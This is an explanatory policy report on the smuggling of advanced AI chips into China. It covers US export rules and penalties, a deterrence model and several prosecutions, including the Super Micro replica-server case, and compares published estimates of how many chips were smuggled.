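# AI chip smuggling into China: would due-diligence duties, whistleblower rewards and surety bonds stop it?

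## Which AI chips may not go to China, who enforces the rules, and why does smuggling pay?

AI chip smuggling is the shipment of advanced processors to buyers, chiefly in China, whom US export controls bar from having them. The United States began restricting these exports in October 2022 to limit the computing power that Chinese companies and the Chinese military could use for AI. Chips have continued to reach China through front companies and through resellers in other countries. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose designs dominate the market, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

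One proposed remedy would require sellers to check their buyers more closely. Another would pay people who report violations. A third would make sellers post a bond, a sum guaranteed by a third party, which the government could claim if the chips were diverted. Whether any of these can work depends on how the chips change hands, what the law forbids, and how much a smuggler stands to gain or lose.

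### From the chip designer to the data centre

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models, which require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions on large tables of numbers. An accelerator does these calculations in parallel on thousands of small arithmetic units, whereas an ordinary processor carries out only a few instructions at a time. Fast memory next to the processor supplies data to those units. High-speed links connect the chips, since training a large model can take many thousands of them working together. Many accelerators descend from graphics cards, so they are commonly called GPUs (graphics processing units).

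Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design accelerators but do not manufacture them. For example, TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes Nvidia's H200 in Taiwan. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro then mounts the accelerators, usually eight of them, in a server with ordinary processors, networking equipment and cooling. The biggest cloud companies buy directly from the server makers. Smaller customers go through a distributor, which buys in bulk, or a reseller, which may hold no stock and just match an order to a supplier. The server goes into a data centre, and the party that holds and uses the chips there is the end user.

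Each sale puts another company between the chip designer and the end user. Nvidia knows which server maker bought its chips, and the server maker knows its distributor, but the distributor may know only what a reseller tells it about where the machines are going. Diversion means sending a controlled item to a user or country other than the one declared or permitted, and it is easier to hide at the end of a long chain of sales.

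A Chinese company can also rent time on chips in someone else's data centre without importing any. Renting is a different legal problem from smuggling, but a company short of computing power may treat the two as substitutes. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Tang and Tran (2026) warn that tighter limits on renting could push buyers back towards hardware, including smuggled hardware.

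### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Its detailed rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence for chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and communication speed between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links and so fell outside the rule. BIS closed that gap a year later by dropping the communication test, and Nvidia released a weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, but it relented over the summer.

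Global policy has swung just as much. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS did not formally withdraw most of the scheme until November 2026, in a rule that also extended licensing requirements to several countries where it saw a risk of diversion.

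US law may require a licence for each of three kinds of movement. An export takes an item from the United States to another country, a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer gives it a new user or a new use within the same foreign country. For example, shipping a server from California to Singapore is an export, sending it on to Malaysia is a reexport, and passing it from one company to another within Malaysia is an in-country transfer.

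The rules also cover chips made outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over certain foreign-made items that depend on American technology or software, including accelerators from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Sending a server with these chips to China can therefore be illegal even if the server has never been in the United States.

BIS decides on licences and imposes civil penalties. It also has its own agents, who can subpoena records, seize goods, make arrests, and inspect a buyer's premises before a licence is granted or after goods are shipped. Abroad, they can investigate only as far as applicable law permits, and in practice they usually need the host government's consent. The Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases. Both agencies can bring proceedings over the same diversion.

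### What a seller may legally send to China

As of 9 December 2026, a company may sell AI chips to China up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 if it first gets a licence. BIS presumes it will refuse licences for anything stronger.

This policy took effect on 15 January 2026 under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A chip qualifies if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data can move between the processor and its memory.

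According to Nvidia's specifications, the H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and it has a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, just under the processing limit. The B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H200's Hopper generation, scores about 36,000, well over the limit.

For chips below the line, BIS reviews each application on its merits. The seller must certify, among other things, that:

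- sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or use up factory capacity that those customers need;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before they leave.

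The relaxation covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for reexports and in-country transfers, so a reseller in Singapore that asked to send H200s on to Shanghai should expect a refusal. The presumption also holds for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a Chinese internet company may get a licence for H200s in Beijing even though its Malaysian subsidiary would probably be refused one.

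The detour through the United States also lets the government collect money. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that he would allow the sales in return for a 25% fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The government charges the fee as a tariff when the Taiwanese-made chips enter the United States for testing, probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Tang and Tran doubt that the conditions have much effect once the chips arrive in China, because a buyer can redirect them or hide behind a shell company, and US officials have little power to investigate there.

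The legal trade has stalled. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, put Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. The US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. By then the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, had restricted imports, and some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland.

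Blackwell exports to China are still barred, but only by regulation, and BIS could permit them as it did the H200. Congress may soon remove that discretion. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden, reads it as banning Blackwell exports to China for the next 18 months (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The ban comes from the AI Overwatch Act, which, according to Faisal, would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. A companion measure, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sold abroad.

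The bill has not passed. On 9 December it was heading to the House Rules Committee and still needed votes in both chambers, according to The News International's *US defense bill proposes new AI chip export curbs on China* (2026). The House passed its own earlier version of the defence bill in July, by 216 votes to 212, as Lee reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026), but the negotiated December text needs new votes.

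### The penalties

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, the maximum civil fine for each violation is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The government raises the fixed sum each year for inflation; it was $308,901 for 2021–22, according to guidance from Stony Brook University. The fixed sum hardly matters for AI chips, because twice the value exceeds $300,000 for any deal worth more than $150,000, and a single eight-chip server can cost more than that.

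BIS can also revoke a violator's licences and bar it from exporting any controlled goods. It must first give notice and offer a hearing. It can consider how serious the violation was and whether the company cooperated, so a fine may be far below the maximum.

Criminal penalties require a wilful violation. A court can fine the offender up to $1 million and send an individual to prison for up to 20 years. A convicted offender also forfeits the smuggled goods, property used in the crime, and the gross proceeds, so someone who bought servers for $30 million and sold them for $45 million would owe the whole $45 million, not just the profit. The Commerce Department may also bar a convicted person from exporting for up to ten years, and may extend the bar to companies and people with close ties to the offender.

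### When smuggling pays

These penalties are heavy, but how much they deter smuggling depends on how likely offenders are to have to pay them and whether they have the money to do so.

In the basic economic model of crime, from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), people break the law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from obeying it. Someone indifferent to risk compares the gain with the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, so a 10% chance of a $10 million fine deters them as much as a 20% chance of a $5 million fine. On this reasoning, a government can make up for a low detection rate by raising the fine, which costs almost nothing, instead of paying for more investigators.

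Steven Shavell, an economist of law, described the limit of that remedy in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone who is judgment-proof has too few assets to pay what the law demands, so any penalty beyond those assets is no further deterrent. Shavell had accidents in mind, such as a small firm that might cause more damage than it could pay for. The point also applies to deliberate offences, perhaps with more force, because a smuggler can arrange in advance to hold few assets.

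Put together, the two ideas give a simple condition. Smuggling pays if

**G > p × min(F, W)**

Here G is the gain from the diversion, p is the chance of being caught and made to pay, F is the fine, and W is the wealth that the authorities can reach. They can collect at most min(F, W), the smaller of the fine and that wealth. W has to be measured when the fine is collected, by which time the proceeds may be in another country or paid out to the owners.

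A hypothetical reseller buys 100 servers for $30 million, names a customer in a permitted country, and diverts the servers to China, gaining $15 million. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the purchase, or $60 million. BIS might base the fine on the resale instead, which would raise the maximum, but the purchase price is the more cautious choice. If the reseller has at least $60 million that the government can collect, a 25% chance of paying the full fine makes the expected fine $15 million, which cancels out the gain.

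The required 25% chance of the maximum fine depends on the profit margin, not the size of the shipment, because the maximum fine rises in proportion to the value of the deal. In this example, the smuggler's gain is half the purchase price. If Chinese buyers were desperate enough to pay the reseller twice the purchase price, the required chance would be 50%. A smaller fine also raises the required chance: if BIS settled the original case for $30 million, it would again be 50%.

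Now suppose that the authorities can reach only $2 million of the reseller's assets. The reseller might be a company with a rented office and a bank account, which could still handle a $30 million order if the buyer paid in advance. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would lose only $2 million and still come out $13 million ahead. Congress could raise the maximum fine from $60 million to $600 million without deterring it. The chance of detection needed to deter a reseller rises as its reachable assets shrink. It is 75% for a reseller with $20 million within reach and 100% for one with $15 million, and below that detection alone is not enough.

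The condition also shows which term each remedy would have to change. Stricter checks on buyers and rewards for informants are ways of raising p. A duty to check buyers could also make a large seller with plenty of assets liable for a sale, where otherwise only a penniless reseller would be. A bond raises W because it sets money aside before the chips ship.

Export policy affects G, which depends on how much more a Chinese buyer will pay than a buyer elsewhere. Licensed H200 sales should shrink that premium for Hopper chips. But the legal route carries a 25% tariff, needs Beijing's approval and excludes Blackwell chips, so a good part of the premium probably remains.

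The condition counts only fines, but smugglers have other things to fear, most obviously prison. The threat of a 20-year sentence can deter people who have no money to pay a fine, provided they live in the United States or a country that would extradite them. A reseller's owner who stays out of reach of American courts has much less reason to fear prison.

The calculation also leaves out seizure. If agents stop the 100 servers on the way, someone loses $30 million worth of goods. If the Chinese buyer has paid in advance, the loss may fall on that buyer instead of the reseller, but buyers who lose shipments will presumably offer less for the next one, which lowers G.

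Violators can also lose future supply. A server maker that sells billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware every year has far more to lose from an export ban, or from Nvidia's refusal to deal with it, than from a $60 million fine. But future supply is worth almost nothing to a company registered last spring to handle one order.

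## How do restricted chips reach China?

In most cases that have reached court, the AI chips left the United States openly. An exporter named a customer in a country where the chips could go without a licence and shipped the servers there, and somebody then sent them on to China. The smugglers hid the real buyer and the final shipment.

Most of the detail comes from prosecutors, who present only their side. An indictment is a formal accusation by a grand jury, which normally hears only the prosecution's evidence. A superseding indictment replaces an earlier one in the same case, often to add defendants or charges. Neither proves the allegations, so it matters which of them defendants have admitted.

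### The usual route

A Chinese buyer that cannot order from an American server maker needs another company to do it. Sometimes that company is a shell. In a Florida case from November 2025, prosecutors said the defendants had bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that, despite its name, had never dealt in property. Kozlowskyj (2026) reports in *AI Chip Smuggling* that a Florida company received $4 million to buy Nvidia chips for Chinese firms. Other fronts are working resellers with a website and a product list, such as EarthMade Computer in California. Prosecutors charged its owner in 2026.

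The server maker will want to know who is going to use the machines. Smugglers usually name a firm in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because exporters generally needed no licence to send the chips there during the years these cases cover. Somebody signs a certificate saying that this firm is the end user and that the goods are not going to China. The firm may be part of the scheme, or the smugglers may just be using its name.

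Shipping documents can also misstate the goods. In a Texas case, prosecutors said workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels on chips with those of a made-up brand, Sandkyan. The documents then described the chips as ordinary computer parts.

Once the servers are in Southeast Asia, a shipping company may repackage them before sending them to China. This second leg is a reexport and needs a US licence. The first leg is illegal too if the exporter knows the servers will end up in China.

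Payments can be easier to trace than the goods. EarthMade received more than $176 million in ten months from two shipping companies in Malaysia, according to Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. Shipping companies normally charge for moving goods and have no obvious reason to pay for hundreds of servers.

### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution so far concerns Super Micro Computer, a server maker in San Jose, California. On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men:

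- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board;
- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office;
- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

The indictment refers only to a "U.S. Manufacturer", but press reports identify it as Super Micro, which has since cut ties with all three.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers in its own name. Super Micro assembled many of these in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics company then put them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. To get the orders past Super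 Micro's compliance staff, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly forged records showing that Company-1 would use the servers itself.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That figure covers all its purchases, though press reports often give it as the value of the smuggled goods. The only diversion the Department of Justice has put a value on is of servers sent to China between late April and mid-May 2025, worth at least $510 million. If a server costs between $300,000 and $500,000, that would be 1,000 to 1,700 machines.

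Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, describes it as a Bangkok company behind Thailand's national AI effort and lists Alibaba among several end customers. Reuters' *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's report that the company is OBON Corp, which Reuters could not verify. Alibaba denies any dealings with OBON or Super Micro and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged OBON or Alibaba.

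If Bloomberg is right, the size of the orders should have raised concern. According to The Star, OBON said in May 2024 that it would put Nvidia servers in a small data centre. At the same assumed prices, $2.5 billion buys 5,000 to 8,000 servers. An eight-chip server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so running them all would take 50 to 80 megawatts before cooling, and a seller could have asked where that much electricity was coming from.

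#### The replica servers

Company-1 allegedly could not show its servers to an inspector because the servers were already in China. So the defendants set out thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working physical replicas. They displayed some of them in August 2025, when Super Micro came to audit Company-1, its customer, at the company's rented warehouse.

One defendant also allegedly steered the audit towards a reviewer he expected to approve the shipments (Quartz, 2026). Within days, BIS ordered a freeze on shipments to the buyer, and the freeze was still in force when prosecutors brought charges in March 2026.

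The Commerce Department later arranged its own inspection. Before it took place, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas, using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers so they could move them onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, dates the staging to December 2025 and adds that Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection.

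Replicas like these can fool an inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels, but probably not one who picks a few machines at random and switches them on.

#### Shao and Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, as a defendant. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao used his own companies to hide that his server orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power. One of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors repeat the allegation about replica servers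 in the new indictment.

The US Justice Department's charges against three tech executives appear to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. Megaspeed is not a defendant. It has said that its business is lawful and that it is conducting an internal inquiry.

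Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) summarizes the indictment's account of how the orders went through. The outlet produced the article with AI tools from official and press reports, so its finer details may be unreliable. By this account, the server maker placed a compliance hold on Megaspeed in about late February 2025, and Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers on Shao's behalf, and said in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

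Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025. In July, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order another 256 servers. In the autumn, Liaw sent Shao a screenshot of a *New York Times* article about whether China was buying banned Nvidia chips, and Shao replied with a sobbing emoji.

If these allegations are true, the compliance staff correctly identified a bad customer, and Liaw, a board member of their own company, bypassed them. Better information about the buyer would not have helped much, because Liaw already knew who it was.

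Jensen Huang has argued that diversion is hard for Nvidia to control. He told senators that it probably came from the company's "customer's customer's customer", Oreskovic reports. That may well be true of many cases, but in this case the most prominent defendant sat on the board of a company that buys chips directly from Nvidia. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Huang. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no evidence of Megaspeed diverting its chips, but promised to look further.

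#### What is alleged, admitted and proved

Only Sun has pleaded guilty. On 8 October 2026 he admitted four counts, which AsiaOne lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment charged him with only the first three. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that the court will sentence him in September 2027.

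Sun's plea is good evidence that a conspiracy existed, since conspiring requires at least one other person. It does not establish every detail in the indictment or prove the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang and Shao are fugitives. No jury has heard the evidence, so the $510 million figure, the orders for Megaspeed and Liaw's part in them remain allegations.

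Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. According to Constantin, the company denied in August that any of its current top managers had known about the scheme.

Several parties had a chance to stop the shipments. Super Micro could have inspected Company-1's servers earlier and more thoroughly. The logistics company handled the machines when it moved them into plain boxes, although it may not have known what the law required. Company-1's executives knew the most, but prosecutors say they were part of the scheme.

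### Four other cases

#### Singapore and the $390 million of servers

The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip, according to K. Shanmugam, the country's home affairs minister. In late February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud. In March the authorities valued the transactions at $390 million.

Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia. Shanmugam said the servers might contain Nvidia chips and that Singapore did not yet know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

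Prosecutors accused the men of lying to the suppliers about who would use the servers. One of them allegedly named a company called Luxuriate Your Life as the end user. Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' export controls, but it can prosecute someone who deceives a seller. The case is also easier to prove this way, because the lie is a crime wherever the servers ended up. The court adjourned the case several times in 2025 while investigators waited for information from abroad.

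The suppliers were probably best placed to stop these sales, because they heard the alleged lies and could have visited the supposed end users. Once the servers had left for Malaysia, Singapore's authorities had much less power over them.

#### Zheng, Kelly and English

In one case the sellers stopped the deal. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China through Thailand. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, English, claiming to act for a Thai company, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, 600 of which contained controlled chips. He signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

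While the seller was preparing a compliance review, English made the mistake of asking it to copy Zheng and Kelly into the emails. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. The chips' manufacturer tried to verify the Thai end user but could not, and the sale fell through.

Two months later, English asked the same seller for 500 servers on behalf of a second Thai company, but that deal failed too. The alleged conspirators seem to have lost little by trying, and prosecutors did not charge them until nearly two years later.

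Kozlowskyj argues that the smugglers are organised, adaptive networks, not opportunistic individuals. The Super Micro allegations fit that description, but the three men in this case look like opportunists who had noticed, in Kelly's words, "millions of dollars in profits per order". Kelly drafted a message to potential partners that mentioned customers in China, and Zheng had to tell him to remove the reference to China. Checks that catch people like this may do little against a group with an insider at the server maker.

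#### Greg Lui and EarthMade

Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade, on 1 October 2026. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes an arrest on a three-count indictment. The allegations against him remain unproven, although some reports have called him convicted.

Prosecutors say that in 2023 and 2024 a US man and others bought more than $300 million worth of controlled servers and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. They allegedly gave the American manufacturers false documents about the end users. Prokerala's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) describes one order, in January 2024, for 27 servers worth about $7.6 million. The servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur with a packing list indicating that the chips inside needed a licence to go to China.

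According to the indictment, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official in March 2024 to say that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. So at least one foreign official may have known about a diversion two and a half years before Lui's arrest. It is unclear whether Malaysia told the US government, or whether the official understood that the shipment broke American law.

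The server makers could have checked the declared end users. EarthMade's bank could also have noticed that two shipping companies were paying for servers.

#### Alan Hsu and Hao Global

A guilty plea in Texas is the strongest evidence that the usual methods work. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling and illegal exports. The Justice Department announced the pleas that December, as part of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. It said Hsu and the company had used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and that more than $50 million had come from China to pay for the scheme.

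Prosecutors charged two other men in related cases, including the one about the Sandkyan labels. The government also seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

American agents could make those seizures because the goods and the money were within their reach. In the Super Micro case, the servers went into plain boxes somewhere in Southeast Asia, where a search would have needed the host government's help. The real machines had allegedly gone by the time the Commerce Department sent an inspector.

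### Renting chips and ordering Huawei's dies

Renting time on chips in a data centre abroad is not smuggling, because the hardware stays where it is. However, in November 2026 BIS adopted a rule aimed at remote access.

Megaspeed shows how hard it can be for an outsider to tell renting from smuggling. A company that rents out computing power has a good reason to buy thousands of servers and may openly have Chinese customers. It becomes a smuggler if it sends the servers to those customers instead of keeping them in its data centres. The orders look the same in both cases, so the seller has to find out where the servers are after delivery.

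The Chinese technology company Huawei found another way around the controls. It designs its own Ascend AI processors but has struggled to get enough of them made in China. Since 2020, US rules have barred TSMC from manufacturing chips for Huawei without a licence. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found that TSMC had made the die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) in an Ascend 910B processor.

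TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after noticing that a chip it made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later reported that, according to officials, TSMC had made more than two million of these chips and Huawei had obtained them through shell companies.

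As in server smuggling, a front company lied about the end user. But Huawei was having its own design manufactured, so tracking Nvidia's chips or inspecting data centres in Malaysia would not have exposed the scheme. TSMC was the obvious party to stop it, because a contract manufacturer receives the layout of every chip it makes, and a large AI processor from a little-known customer is a reason to ask questions.

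### How the cases came to light

Prosecutors have said little about what first made them suspicious, and the tip in Singapore is the clearest exception. The Star reports that BIS played a central part in the Super Micro investigation. BIS had frozen shipments to the buyer months before the arrests, but it has not explained why. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in December 2026 that the investigation had lasted more than a year. The *New York Times* article on Megaspeed appeared in October 2025, so it is hard to tell whether the reporting prompted any of the investigation or followed it.

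It is difficult to say which detection method works best, partly because the known cases include only schemes that somebody noticed. They would leave out a smuggler who sent no careless emails and had no cameras in the warehouse.

| Case | Route and value | Status | How it came to light | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro and Company-1 | US, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China; $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw awaits trial; Chang is a fugitive | Trigger not public; BIS central to the investigation | Super Micro, through better audits; the logistics company |
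| Shao and Megaspeed | Alleged order for more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company | Shao charged, a fugitive | Trigger not public | Super Micro, which already had a hold on Megaspeed |
| Singapore | Singapore to Malaysia, final destination unclear; $390 million | Three men charged with fraud in 2025 | Anonymous tip | Dell and Super Micro, by checking end users |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Planned route through Thailand; $170 million first order | Three men charged; neither sale completed | Trigger not public; the seller had noticed a suspicious email list | The seller and the chip manufacturer, which did stop it |
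| Lui and EarthMade | Malaysia and Singapore to China; more than $300 million | Lui charged, not convicted | Trigger not public | The server makers; EarthMade's bank |
| Hsu and Hao Global | US to China and elsewhere; at least $160 million, including attempts | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty | Trigger not public | Chip sellers; US customs |

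## How many chips are smuggled, and how good are the estimates?

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so a B200 counts as about 2.3 and an older A100 as about 0.3. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and about 3% of the world's.

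Epoch is 90% confident that the true figure falls in this range. It built two models, one of chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and one of chips on sale inside China, and averaged their results.

### Counting chips on the way out

The first model starts from a list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and journalism. It excludes attempts known to have failed. The list totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and nearly 90% of that comes from two entries, the servers that Company-1 bought from Super Micro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000).

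The Megaspeed entry comes from a Bloomberg report rather than an indictment. According to the report, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted, though some could be in a warehouse.

A rough version of the calculation, using middle values, goes like this:

1. Epoch assumes that at least half of Company-1's servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Counting three-quarters of Company-1's and half of Megaspeed's reduces the 282,000 to about 190,000.
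2. Taking off another 20% for inaccurate reporting leaves about 150,000.
3. Epoch guesses that about 25% of smuggling has come to light. Dividing 150,000 by 25% gives 600,000.

Epoch's own simulation repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total. The median total is 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate in the last step matters most. With the same 150,000, a 10% rate would give 1.5 million and a 60% rate only 250,000. Epoch puts the upper end at 80% in its main text and 60% in a note. Its median draws on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch also argues that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments, which seems reasonable for large schemes. But a tax authority gets a tax return from every taxpayer, whereas BIS gets no regular report on where exported servers are, so 25% may be too high,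 which would make the true total larger.

### Counting chips on sale in China

China does not forbid the sale of these chips, so vendors can advertise them. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them.

Epoch AI estimates smuggling by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Sales per vendor are by far the larger source of uncertainty. With 75 vendors, total sales would be about 15,000 chips a year at the bottom of that range and 900,000 at the top. Epoch then scales the result up to include the chips that go straight to users rather than through vendors, which it assumes are about 18% of those smuggled. The model's median is 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

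A *Financial Times* investigation provides a partial check on Epoch's estimate. It found that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips had been smuggled in about three months of 2025, which Epoch converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's median estimate for the whole year averages 120,000 a quarter. If that is right, the investigation found little more than a third of the trade.

The two models agree fairly well, but averaging them gives a lower bound of 290,000, which is higher than either model's own. That would be justified if the models' errors were independent, because they would then tend to offset each other. But the models share five cases, and both rely on guesses about how many of the chips were Blackwells, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than Epoch's range.

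### The 2024 estimate of 140,000 chips

Grunewald and Fist (2025) give a much lower figure in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000.

Grunewald and Fist also multiplied the number of vendors by sales per vendor, using figures from press reports. Separately, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives about 98,000 chips, close to the 100,000 they report. They call this data "patchy and likely unreliable". Some listings may be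 fake, and different brokers may be advertising the same stock.

The 140,000 and the 660,000 differ mostly because they measure different things. The CNAS figure covers one year and counts every chip as one. Epoch's covers everything through 2025 and gives a Blackwell chip more than twice the weight of an H100. Epoch also had evidence that did not exist in June 2025, above all the Super Micro indictment. Its report lines the estimates up by year, with 90% ranges in brackets:

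| Year | Source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

For 2024 the two chip counts are close. The gap in H100-equivalents is larger because Epoch thinks fewer of the chips were old A100s.

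The 2025 figure in the third row comes from Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Zakaria projected it from the CNAS figure for 2024 but gave it a far narrower range. The projection is unlikely to be more certain than the estimate it is based on.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk's estimate builds on the CNAS one and Epoch took its vendor numbers for 2024 from the CNAS paper. If CNAS overestimated how much a typical vendor sells, the other two estimates are probably too high as well.

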